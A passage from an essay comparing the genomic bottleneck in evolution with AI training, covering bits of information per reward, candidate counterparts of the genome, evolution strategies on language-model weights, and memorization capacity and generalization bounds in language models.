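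| RL on a set of math problems | 1 per attempt | 320,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model | 1 per attempt | 5.3 million | 660 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 pretraining | about 3 per token | 10 trillion | about 4 terabytes |

By this measure, an RL run can supply only about as much information as the strict limit allows evolution to have added to the human genome since the split from chimpanzees, while pretraining can supply tens of millions of times more. These figures are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a network may absorb much less than it receives. GPT-4 probably absorbed a good deal, since Ord estimates that its weights had room for about 3 bits per training token, roughly what each token supplied.

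Since RL improves models, a few bits must be able to change a model's performance substantially. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how few are enough in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a language model with about 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all, which shifted the model's existing weights along fixed directions. RL raised the model's score on a set of school math problems from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent. They suggest that imitation makes a model store every detail of a solution, relevant or not, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. The model may have met similar problems in pretraining, which would make this final training easier.

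*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a similar explanation, which it labels speculative. Most of the bits in pretraining concern things that don't matter for a given task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while every bit of reward concerns success. RL can therefore make a small, precise change to a capable model. It could not teach a model language from scratch, because that takes far more bits than rewards supply. The 13 numbers are like the few mutations that lengthen a burrow, because nearly everything either change relies on was already in place.

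A developer can also give a model more than 1 bit of feedback at a time. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 can carry 3.3 bits, and a written critique of 1,024 tokens up to about 17,600. Most of that capacity would go unused in practice, but a developer can choose to send more information, whereas natural selection cannot provide an animal with a description of its mistakes.

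### From training to a working copy

Directly trained networks run on their stored weights, so they have no developmental process that limits how the stored information is read. Gradient descent also corrects each weight separately, whereas selection depends on mutations occurring and on the animals that carry them developing and then succeeding or failing.

What a network learns is also written back to its weights without an extra step, and a developer can continue training from a copy of them. According to Thinking Machines, today's leading models have more than a trillion weights. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes. In the example with four offspring, selection would need 8 trillion generations to write that much into a genome.

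## What corresponds to the genome in AI training

Comparing a trillion weights with the bits of information that natural selection puts into a genome assumes that the weights correspond to the genome. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and its rules for changing synapses. In AI, engineers choose the architecture, and gradient descent is itself the rule for changing weights. On that view, gradient descent corresponds to the brain's way of learning, not to natural selection. Whether AI training lacks a genomic bottleneck depends partly on which comparison is right.

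### Weights as the genome

Most evolutionary arguments about AI pair natural selection with gradient descent, and so the genome with the weights. Both processes change stored information in small steps that tend to improve a score. On this match the bottleneck is absent. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each holds

70 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bits = 1.12 × 10¹² bits = 140 gigabytes,

about 190 times the capacity of the human genome.

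Inheritance in language models can also differ from inheritance in organisms. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which examines whether a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, notes that a model can set its mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do. Its lineage then copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. The paper also describes a possible "Lamarckian" lineage, in which models pass on traits they have acquired.

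If gradient descent stands for evolution, the usual candidate for learning within a lifetime is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a correction from the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared pretraining, which gives a model the ability to learn in context, to evolution, which gave people the ability to learn during their lives. By Patel's figures, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has room in its weights for only 0.07 bits per training token. In a conversation, it adds about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, some 35 million times as much.

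The model's working data during a conversation isn't written back into its weights. If the weights correspond to the genome, then AI, like biology, lacks write-back at this level, although a developer can save the conversation and train the model on it later.

The match has a weak point, which Patel raised with Karpathy. A model's weights do the work of a brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain no brain, and one has to grow. (Patel gave the size of human DNA as three gigabytes. That is right for a text file with one byte per letter, but four times what the genome can hold at 2 bits per base pair.)

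### Code as the genome

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, prefers a different match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The genome corresponds to the code that defines and trains a network, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to running the trained network. The only counterpart to natural selection is the engineers who write the code. Pope's argument about fast capability gains relies on a similar match, in which evolution corresponds to a search over architectures and training settings.

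On this match, a bottleneck appears. If the code takes up 5 megabytes, the weights of the 70-billion-weight model hold

140 gigabytes ÷ 5 megabytes = 28,000

times as much. The list of connections in a human brain is about 600,000 times larger than the genome's capacity, so the mismatch in AI is smaller but still large. It also widens as networks grow, because the code hardly changes. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 162,000 times the size of the same 5 megabytes of code. Its program defines one kind of layer and repeats it 126 times, which accounts for nearly all of the 405 billion weights. That definition is much like a wiring rule.

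The rest of the information in the weights comes from the training data. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and identifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. The data could therefore hold up to 32 terabytes, more than 200 times as much as the 70-billion-weight model. A child's experience likewise supplies information in the brain that the genome does not. One reply to CuriousApe11 suggests that cultural evolution would correspond to changes in how people produce the training data.

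Whether the mismatch counts as a bottleneck depends on whether the training data counts as inherited or as part of the environment. A developer can store the data and reuse it for the next model, but a child cannot relive its parents' experiences. If the data counts as inherited, very little is missing from the inheritance, because the code, the data in its original order and the random starting numbers together determine the finished weights, apart from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. If the data counts as environment, the code is a narrow channel much like the genome.

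Even then, developers need the channel only once, because they can copy the trained weights, whereas every child has to start from a genome.

What a model inherits from its predecessor also varies. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats gradient descent within a single training run as development, and places evolution at the level of whole trained models, which developers copy, modify or abandon. A descendant may inherit its parent's weights, architecture, dataset or training recipe. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of material, passes on all of the parent's weights, while training a new model from random numbers passes on none. The second case is much closer to reproduction through a genome, although the engineers also remember what they learned from the previous model.

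Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm. Automated search is best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for anyone to design, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of compute to run but work by a few general principles. His account fairly describes how engineers arrived at today's training methods. In-context learning is a partial exception, because gradient descent produced it without an engineer designing it. In an update to his essay, Byrnes accepts that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learns in a limited sense as information passes through its layers, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

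Researchers have also begun to automate the search over training code. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) contrasts language models, which begin as random networks, with precocial animals, which are well developed at birth. It searches for short programs that generate practice material for a network. Earlier work had shown that training first on artificial material, such as formal languages or simple grid simulations called cellular automata, speeds up later learning from human text. Testing each candidate program would normally mean pretraining a new network from scratch, so PRECOCIAL uses a form of continued training that takes less compute. Its search led to better predictions than a more direct search did, with 2.5 times fewer pretraining steps. This method is quite close to the biological arrangement, because an outer loop improves a short program that affects the network only through training.

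### Training as evolution and learning combined

Zador suggests that network training corresponds to both loops, evolution and individual learning. An animal's own experience is a small part of the data behind its behavior, Zador argues, and the rest comes from the lives of quadrillions of earlier individuals. A network that starts from random numbers has no ancestors, so its training data has to supply what an animal gets from evolution. The closest thing to ancestry is transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. Zador notes that transfer learning usually passes on all or much of the connection matrix, whereas a genome passes on far less information.

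Karpathy takes a similar view, calling pretraining "crappy evolution". Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents, which gives reinforcement learning a workable starting point. Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of acquiring knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy accepted much of this and distinguished between the facts a model picks up in pretraining and the general procedures it develops for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls a "cognitive core". The result would be more like what Patel thinks a genome passes on.

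According to Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should make sense of the world from raw experience, as animals do, without first imitating people. Karpathy replied that animals do not really start from scratch, because evolution has already prepared them.

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more skeptical of any match. Patel offered two human counterparts for pretraining, the first 15 or so years of life and the billions of years of evolution. Sutskever thought pretraining was an attempt to fill both roles but differed greatly from each. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model is trained on and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models of the time made.

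Alexander and Yudkowsky had difficulty with the two levels in their conversation about morality. Alexander asked why most children punished for stealing come to think stealing is wrong, rather than learning only to avoid getting caught. He suggested that if evolution gave human brains a structure that makes them learn the moral rule, engineers might be able to build the same structure into an AI. Yudkowsky replied that no loss function and no amount of gradient descent on a huge network would produce anything like a human with 7.5 megabytes of inherited wiring information and a childhood.

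Alexander then put the question more abstractly, describing a brain and an AI as each a "blob of compute" with certain structural parameters that receives training data. On this view, evolution and the size of the genome matter only because they set the parameters, so an AI with the same size, parameters and data as a child should learn the same lesson about stealing. Alexander thought this might be true by definition, while Yudkowsky thought it was obviously false. Yudkowsky argued that evolution took millions of generations to produce a brain that learns in its own way, and that the brain then applied its learning algorithms to a lifetime of experience. Gradient descent on the same experience would be a different process, and the data would not be in the right format for it.

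Alexander reread this and found the mistake. In humans, evolutionary learning and childhood learning happen at different times and through different algorithms, but in AI one algorithm does both in one step. Yudkowsky agreed that overlooking this difference would cause the confusion, though he did not expect AGI to come entirely from systems that learn in this one-step way.

Alexander may have conceded too much. If the "structural parameters" include the brain's own learning rules and reward circuits, then a machine that shared them and had the same experiences should turn out much like the child. Yudkowsky was describing a different experiment, in which gradient descent replaces those rules. Engineers could in principle write the inherited 7.5 megabytes into their code, but nobody knows what to write. Yudkowsky said in the same chat that nobody can explain how genetic wiring algorithms give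 rise to empathy.

In a reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes traced some of these disagreements to differing views of psychology. Byrnes thinks that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including its architecture and rewards. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. What best corresponds to the genome probably depends on which view is right. If the genome mainly specifies a learner and what it finds rewarding, training code is a good counterpart. If it specifies many ready-made mental abilities, it is more like the weights of a partly trained network, though far more compressed.

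### Reward models as inherited drives

Part of the genome's work may have a closer counterpart in post-training. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem learns from experience, like a network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals that guide this learning.

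Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, builds on this idea in another of Patel's interviews, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers like simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many specialized ones, which train different brain areas at different ages. Patel pointed out that this would help explain how such a small genome could be enough, because a reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand such lines, at 80 characters each, would take up 80 kilobytes, about 1 percent of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes.

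Surveys of cell types in the mouse brain give this some support. Researchers have found many more unusual types in the regions that Marblestone assigns to the steering subsystem than in the cortex. Marblestone thinks that an innate circuit needs its own cell types, because the molecules on a cell's surface determine which other cells it connects to. The cortex repeats a fairly uniform pattern and needs fewer. But this evidence is indirect, and Marblestone acknowledges that nobody yet knows how most of these cells connect or what they do.

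In AI, rewards often come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. It then scores the first network's replies during reinforcement learning. Like the steering subsystem, a reward model guides another learner, but it avoids the genomic bottleneck because it is usually a pretrained language model with billions of weights. It can therefore score politeness or honesty using concepts it has already learned, whereas genes have to set up a drive before the brain has learned any concepts.

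A program that checks whether a math answer is correct is closer in size to the genome, since it may take only a few lines. But engineers write it on purpose and can test it before they use it.

Drives also remain active throughout a person's life, whereas developers normally use a reward model only in training. Sutskever recalled reading about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever tentatively suggests that emotions adjust people's running estimate of how well things are going, in a way that evolution hardcoded. One case recalled in an interview is weak evidence. If the suggestion is right, though, a reward model used only in training replaces just part of what inherited drives do, unless the trained network has absorbed the rest.

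### Evolutionary search without a genome

The matches so far bundle together two things that can come apart, the search rule and the object that it changes. As search rules, selection and gradient descent are mathematically related. Suppose a parent's genome is a list of continuous numbers, x, with fitness f(x). The parent has two offspring, one an exact copy and the other a mutant, x + m, where m is a small random change that is equally likely in every direction. Only one of them survives to become the next parent. With equal fitness, each has an even chance, and a fitness advantage raises the mutant's chance:

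P(mutant survives) ≈ ½ + c · [f(x + m) − f(x)] ≈ ½ + c · (m · ∇f(x))

Here c measures the strength of selection, and the gradient ∇f(x) lists how steeply fitness rises with each number in the genome. Mutations in opposite directions cancel out on average, except that uphill ones survive slightly more often. If each component of m has variance σ², the average change per generation is

average change ≈ c · σ² · ∇f(x),

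which is a small step along the gradient. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also present a limit in which evolutionary algorithms become equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch version that developers use.

Real evolution breaks every one of these assumptions to some degree. DNA has four letters instead of continuous values, some mutations have large effects, and fitness changes as other organisms evolve. Populations contain many variants at once and can split into species. (Recombination helps here, because in a well-mixed population many small mutations can spread side by side and still add up to a step along the gradient.)

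The two processes also differ in their randomness. In gradient descent, the randomness comes from the choice of training examples, so weights that matter for the same examples tend to move together. In the simple model, each number mutates independently, and any single step is almost entirely random. The equivalence is therefore quite loose, but the derivation holds whatever x represents, whether a set of wiring rules or every weight in a network.

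Researchers have in fact run evolutionary search directly on the weights of language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a method called evolution strategies to models with up to about 8 billion weights. They made 30 variants of a model by adding random noise to all of its weights, gave each variant the same problems, and scored the answers. They then moved the original weights θ toward the noise in the better variants and away from the noise in the worse ones:

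θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

N is the number of variants, εₙ is the noise in variant n, Rₙ is that variant's score relative to the average, and α is the step size.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a solver combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table covers five of the seven models and shows the percentage of puzzles each one solved, with the best of three reinforcement learning set-ups for comparison.

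| Model | Before training | Best RL result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies also beat RL on the other two models. The comparison used only one kind of puzzle, and a wider search over RL settings might have narrowed the gap, but it is surprising that 30 variants were enough. With N random directions among d weights, the alignment between the update and the true gradient is about √(N/d). For 30 variants and 8 billion weights that is 0.00006, where 1 would be perfect alignment, so nearly all of each step is noise. Perhaps most of the noise does little harm and pretraining has already brought the model close to having the skill, as it seems to have done for the model that improved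 at math after RL changed only 13 numbers.

The method also separates the writing limit from the storage limit. A computer can regenerate the noise from the seed of its random number generator, so the scores are the only new information in a run. A run of 1,000 steps with 30 variants and 16-bit scores would supply at most

1,000 × 30 × 16 bits = 480,000 bits = 60 kilobytes,

even though it changes billions of weights. Information enters slowly, as it does in natural selection, but the weights still store the result in full.

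Learning a language from scratch takes much more information. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found that it required large populations, and they used up to 1,048,576 variants per step. They made this practical by building each variant's noise from small matrices, which sped up training of billion-weight models about a hundredfold. Their small language model, which computed only with whole numbers, reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of a different design that they trained by ordinary gradient descent. Both scores are poor by the standard of large language models, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can work. They also proved that if the noise on each weight shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the updates converge to the gradient for a broad class of problems.

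Researchers have looked for uses of evolution strategies where ordinary training struggles. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model to judge its own knowledge. The score compares the model's answer with its separate report on whether it knows the answer, and standard training cannot calculate a gradient across the two. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares evolution strategies with RL on how often at least one of several attempts at a math problem succeeds. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the method can make models lose earlier abilities.

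Selection by itself therefore explains only why information enters the genome slowly. The other limits come from the genome itself. A developer could impose similar limits on gradient descent by training a short set of wiring rules and generating the network's weights from them.

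## The argument that a small genome forces general solutions

Training a network through a short set of wiring rules would be worthwhile if the small genome helps explain why animals cope so well with new situations. There are two arguments for this explanation. According to the compression argument, a short code can't hold a separate response for every situation, so it has to capture structure that many situations share. The relearning argument is that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, so selection favored brains that are good at learning in general.

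The compression argument depends on the genome's limited size, but the relearning argument does not. Even if the genome had unlimited room, parents would have no way to write what they had learned into it.

### A code too short to memorize

Eric Baum, a physicist who moved into AI research, made the compression argument well before Zador did. The abstract of his NASA talk, *What is Thought?* (2004), describes the genome as compact source code and the brain as the running program. Baum argued that a short program can behave well in a complicated world only if it reuses its parts, and that these reused parts capture real features of the world.

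Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, gives the example of a limb. An engineer might specify the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately. In an embryo, the bones grow, muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there, nerves grow toward the muscles, and blood vessels grow toward cells that are short of oxygen. The genetic instructions for this are shorter than the engineer's because they don't repeat the layout of the limb four times. They also adapt more easily, because if a mutation changes a bone, the muscles, nerves and vessels adjust without mutations of their own.

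Zador applies the idea to the brain. The auditory cortex has much the same wiring as the visual cortex, which suggests that one basic circuit can serve very different tasks. Zador proposes that the bottleneck may select for generic rules of this kind, both for wiring neurons together and for changing synapses with experience. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A genome is far too small to store a separate circuit for every situation an animal will meet.
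2. Selection still favors genomes whose animals do well in a great many situations.
3. A short code can achieve this only by using regularities that those situations share.
4. Regularities that held across many past situations will usually hold in new ones.

If this argument is right, a brain that grows from a short code should generalize better than one that grows from a code with room to memorize. The argument also suggests that directly trained networks, which have no such code, should generalize worse.

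Zador illustrates the danger of too much room with a number puzzle. What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The rule 2x gives 10. But the formula

2x + (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, because the extra term is zero at the first four positions, and its fifth value is 42. A formula this flexible can be made to give any fifth value at all, so its success on the first four is no evidence about the next. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers. If it were the wrong rule, it would probably have missed one of the four.

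The same reasoning works for any short code. There are only 2ᵏ different codes of k bits. Suppose a bad code is one that gives the wrong response in at least a fraction ε of cases. The chance that one particular bad code gets n independent cases right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any bad code of k bits does so is at most

2ᵏ · (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the formula gives about 2 in 10 quadrillion, so a 100-bit code that has passed 1,000 tests is almost certainly right more than 90 percent of the time. For a 1,000-bit code, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it provides no such guarantee.

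The guarantee therefore depends on how long the code is relative to the number of cases that have tested it. The code's size relative to the brain it builds isn't in the formula. The guarantee also covers only new cases of the same kind as the old ones. It doesn't apply to a species that moves from the savanna to an office unless the same regularities hold in both places, as the fourth step assumes.

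### Putting a price on each bit

The minimum description length principle expresses the preference for short codes as a sum. Among the rules that might explain some data, it picks the one with the smallest

L(rule) + L(data, given the rule),

where both lengths are in bits. An overly simple rule leaves a long list of errors to correct, while a rule that memorizes everything is about as long as the data itself.

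Shuvaev and colleagues give the genomic bottleneck a similar form. They look for the genome that minimizes

J = E₀(G) + λH(G).

G is the genome, which in their model is a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. E₀(G) is the larger network's error on its task "at birth", before any training of its own. H(G) is the genome's entropy, the amount of information in it, and they use the small network's parameter count as a proxy. λ is a positive number that sets how much error one saved bit is worth. If E₀ counted the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes and λ were 1, J would be the description length above.

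Suppose one genome has 1,000 bits and an error of 0.05, while another has 100,000 bits and an error of 0.04. If λ is one millionth per bit, their scores are 0.051 and 0.14, so the short genome has the better score. If λ is a hundred times smaller, the scores are about 0.050 and 0.041, and the long genome's is better. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues choose a size for the small network and minimize the error at that size. They keep it small because a large enough network could memorize every connection.

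The natural counterpart of λ is less obvious. Maintenance is a better candidate than storage space, which probably doesn't fill this role, since most of the human genome seems to be junk. If each useful base pair takes a fixed amount of selection to maintain, as Wentworth argued, that amount is a fixed penalty per bit, which is what λ is. An inherited feature lasts only if it improves fitness by more than its maintenance penalty, even when the genome has plenty of room for it. The penalty seems to be low in large sexual populations, though, so the pressure toward short codes may be fairly weak.

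### Learning everything again

Ngo made the relearning argument in a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, who agreed with it. Its steps are:

1. Nothing that a person learns is written back to the genome.
2. Selection is too slow to supply the same knowledge, especially where conditions change within a few generations.
3. Every child therefore has to acquire it again during one lifetime.
4. Children who learn quickly, whatever the subject, do better, so selection favors general learning ability.

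Ngo inferred that people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks if the bottleneck had been looser. A network keeps what it learns, so it might come to understand a great deal without becoming as "agentic" as people (roughly, as inclined to pursue goals in the world).

A commenter in the discussion that followed extended the argument, saying that a species would have less need for fluid intelligence if genes could program behavior directly or if one mind could copy its knowledge into another. The commenter thought it "sort of plausible" that humans, as specialists in imitation, are less clever than Neanderthals were.

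This argument has an obvious gap as an explanation of human generality. Rats' maps are not encoded in their genomes either, yet rats have not become general learners on the human scale. Something else must make learning more useful to humans. Zador notes that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Baum's talk attributes most of the difference between human and ape thinking to knowledge that people have accumulated through language. A child can be taught what its parents knew instead of having to rediscover it.

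Language models also face a version of the relearning problem, since they carry no working data from one document to the next. A story may introduce invented characters, or a contract may define its own terms, and the model can predict the rest of the text well only if it learns these as it reads. Gradient descent therefore favors quick learning within a document for much the same reason that selection favors it in Ngo's argument.

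### Simple solutions without a size limit

Baum warned that an AI method that can add knowledge too easily "can (and will) simply memorize examples". Zador's 2019 paper relied on the same traditional view that a network with too many parameters fits its training data but fails on new data.

Larger networks turned out to follow a different pattern, called double descent, which the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank describes in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026). As a network grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises. The error peaks when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. At that size, essentially only one solution fits, and it is distorted to match all the noise in the data. With still more parameters, many solutions fit equally well, training tends to find a smooth one, and the error falls again.

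Wentworth had offered an explanation of this kind in reply to Ngo. Suppose a network has N parameters, and one way of solving the task requires exact values for only M of them. The other N − M can take any values, so the smaller M is, the more settings of the network implement that solution. For example, with 100 parameters that have 16 possible values each, a solution that fixes 10 parameters covers 16⁹⁰ settings, and one that fixes 20 covers 16⁸⁰. The solution that fixes fewer parameters is therefore about a trillion times more likely to be found by choosing settings at random.

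If solutions are plotted with height showing performance, the compact solution is a broad hill and the less compact one is a narrow spike. Evolution and gradient descent both search by making small changes to what they already have, so they are more likely to end up on the broad hill. If so, neither process needs an external size limit to favor compact solutions.

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov disputed a similar argument, the broad-hill argument, in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022. In his example, the whole model is a single square table of numbers. Some tables are redundant, meaning that certain rows are combinations of others. Redundant tables produce simpler behaviors, each of which fills more of the space of possible tables than any one complicated behavior. But complicated behaviors are so much more numerous that a random table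 is almost never redundant. The broad-hill argument therefore works only if simple solutions together fill a large share of the space. Vendrov thinks gradient descent instead favors functions with a small norm, which roughly means functions that stay small and vary gently.

Frank applies the theory of double descent to evolution and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the compression argument. Organisms with more complex gene regulation have more adjustable parameters, so they should generalize better. On this view, yeast should generalize more than bacteria, and animals and plants more than yeast. Long-established regulatory circuits should also generalize better than recent ones. A nervous system that generalizes well would recognize snakes in general, while a more specific one might recognize only the outline of a rattlesnake.

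The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Zador compares the genome with the brain it builds, while Frank compares a regulatory system with the challenges it has faced under selection, so a genome can be small by one measure and large by the other. Even on a generous estimate, selection has added perhaps 19 megabytes to the human genome since the split from chimpanzees, while the conserved part of the genome can hold about 83. Frank's article is purely theoretical, though, and comparing yeast with bacteria would be a weak test because they differ in so many ways. Frank also cites work in which circuits that evolved under varying conditions performed better under new ones, so a varied history may matter as much as the number of parameters.

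### How much a model can hold

Language models don't quite match Wentworth's picture, because they have far more data than they could fit exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of language models by training small ones on random sequences. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

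Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions let that sequence be written in 300 bits, the model must have stored the other 404. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole dataset. The total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data they used. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

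Other estimates are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range in the research as 2 to 4 bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an experiment that found 2 bits when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in its own models.

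Even at 3.6 bits, a model with 70 billion weights can hold only

70 × 10⁹ weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits ≈ 32 gigabytes.

Suppose that it trains on 15 trillion tokens, and that an average token still contains 2.5 bits of information that a good model cannot predict. To memorize all of the text, the model would need to store

15 × 10¹² tokens × 2.5 bits ≈ 3.75 × 10¹³ bits ≈ 4.7 terabytes.

| What stores the information | Capacity in bits | What it would have to list | Bits in that list | Shortfall |
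|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | Every connection in the brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 times |
| 70 billion weights | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | The unpredictable part of the training text | 3.75 × 10¹³ | 150 times |

The weights can store one bit for every 60 training tokens. The shortfall depends on how long the model trains. At 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that minimizes loss for a fixed amount of computing, the shortfall would be about 14-fold.

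A genome is small relative to the brain it builds, but the counting argument concerns the size of the code relative to the evidence that tested it. Comparing a language model's weights with its training data is closer to this. The weights are small relative to the data, so the model is under pressure to compress even though it has no genome. By this measure, a person may be under less pressure. Someone who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience and about 40,000 synapses for each second, though the senses take in a great deal every second.

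When Morris and colleagues switched from random sequences to real text, their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. When the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorized less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples. This is the compression argument applied to a model's weights instead of a genome. After training on the largest datasets, with duplicates removed, the models could complete passages from the training text no more often than passages they had never seen.

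Limited room can't be the whole explanation, however. In "grokking", a network has enough room to memorize its training examples and does so, but after much more training it begins to solve new ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the outcome as a competition between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize.

### What trained models actually contain

A model's capacity is only an upper limit on what it has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a trained model in far fewer bits than its weights take up. An untrained "student" network generates many candidate batches of text. A "teacher" network, which is learning from real text, picks one of them, and the student trains on it. This repeats until the student is nearly as good as the teacher. Anyone with the same starting network and random seed can regenerate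 the candidates, so the description of the student has to record only which candidate the teacher picked each time. Each choice costs about

KL(Q‖P) bits,

where Q is the teacher's probability distribution over text, P is the student's, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. Where the two already agree, the choice costs almost nothing.

For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the description was about 1 bit per weight, and this fell as the models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, even though the largest had about a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. The descriptions may be longer than necessary, because they include things the student learned early and later forgot.

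These models held less than a third of the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, which suggests that lack of room was not what made them generalize. Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference. The capacity experiments ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model with a dataset of 4 million sequences saw each one about 500 times. In the main experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a model saw its text only once. When they trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the upper limit on error that their theory could guarantee was lowest after about one pass, then rose as the model began to memorize.

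That guarantee is a refined form of the counting argument. In its simplest version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + Δ · √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

R is the average error on new examples, R̂ is the average error on the training examples, Δ is the largest possible error, L is the length of the model's description in bits, and n is the number of independent training examples. With Δ = 1, δ = 0.01 and 100 million examples, a model described in a million bits can have an average error at most 0.06 higher on new examples than on training examples. For a model described in a billion bits, the limit on this gap is 1.9, which is useless because no error can exceed 1.

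For years, guarantees of this kind were useless for any good language model. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the first informative guarantees covered only compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. That paper obtained informative guarantees for models with up to 70 billion weights by counting tokens, rather than documents, as examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) then found that the guaranteed limit on the gap between training and test performance shrinks as models grow, partly because larger models appear to store less information per weight. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this trend using descriptions from which the model could be rebuilt.

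Networks without a genomic bottleneck therefore don't have to memorize. Gradient descent finds compact solutions in very large networks, and bigger networks often find more compact ones. But the guarantees apply only to new text from the same source as the training text. They don't cover situations unlike any in training, where an added bottleneck might still help. Early attempts to add one have had mixed results. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020) reported poor performance, while *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found much simpler networks but left better generalization as a hypothesis.

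### Short programs that take a long time to run

A short description also doesn't guarantee predictable behavior. Vendrov gives the example of the 3n + 1 rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Someone who had watched this short program run on a few numbers would have little idea what it would do with the next.

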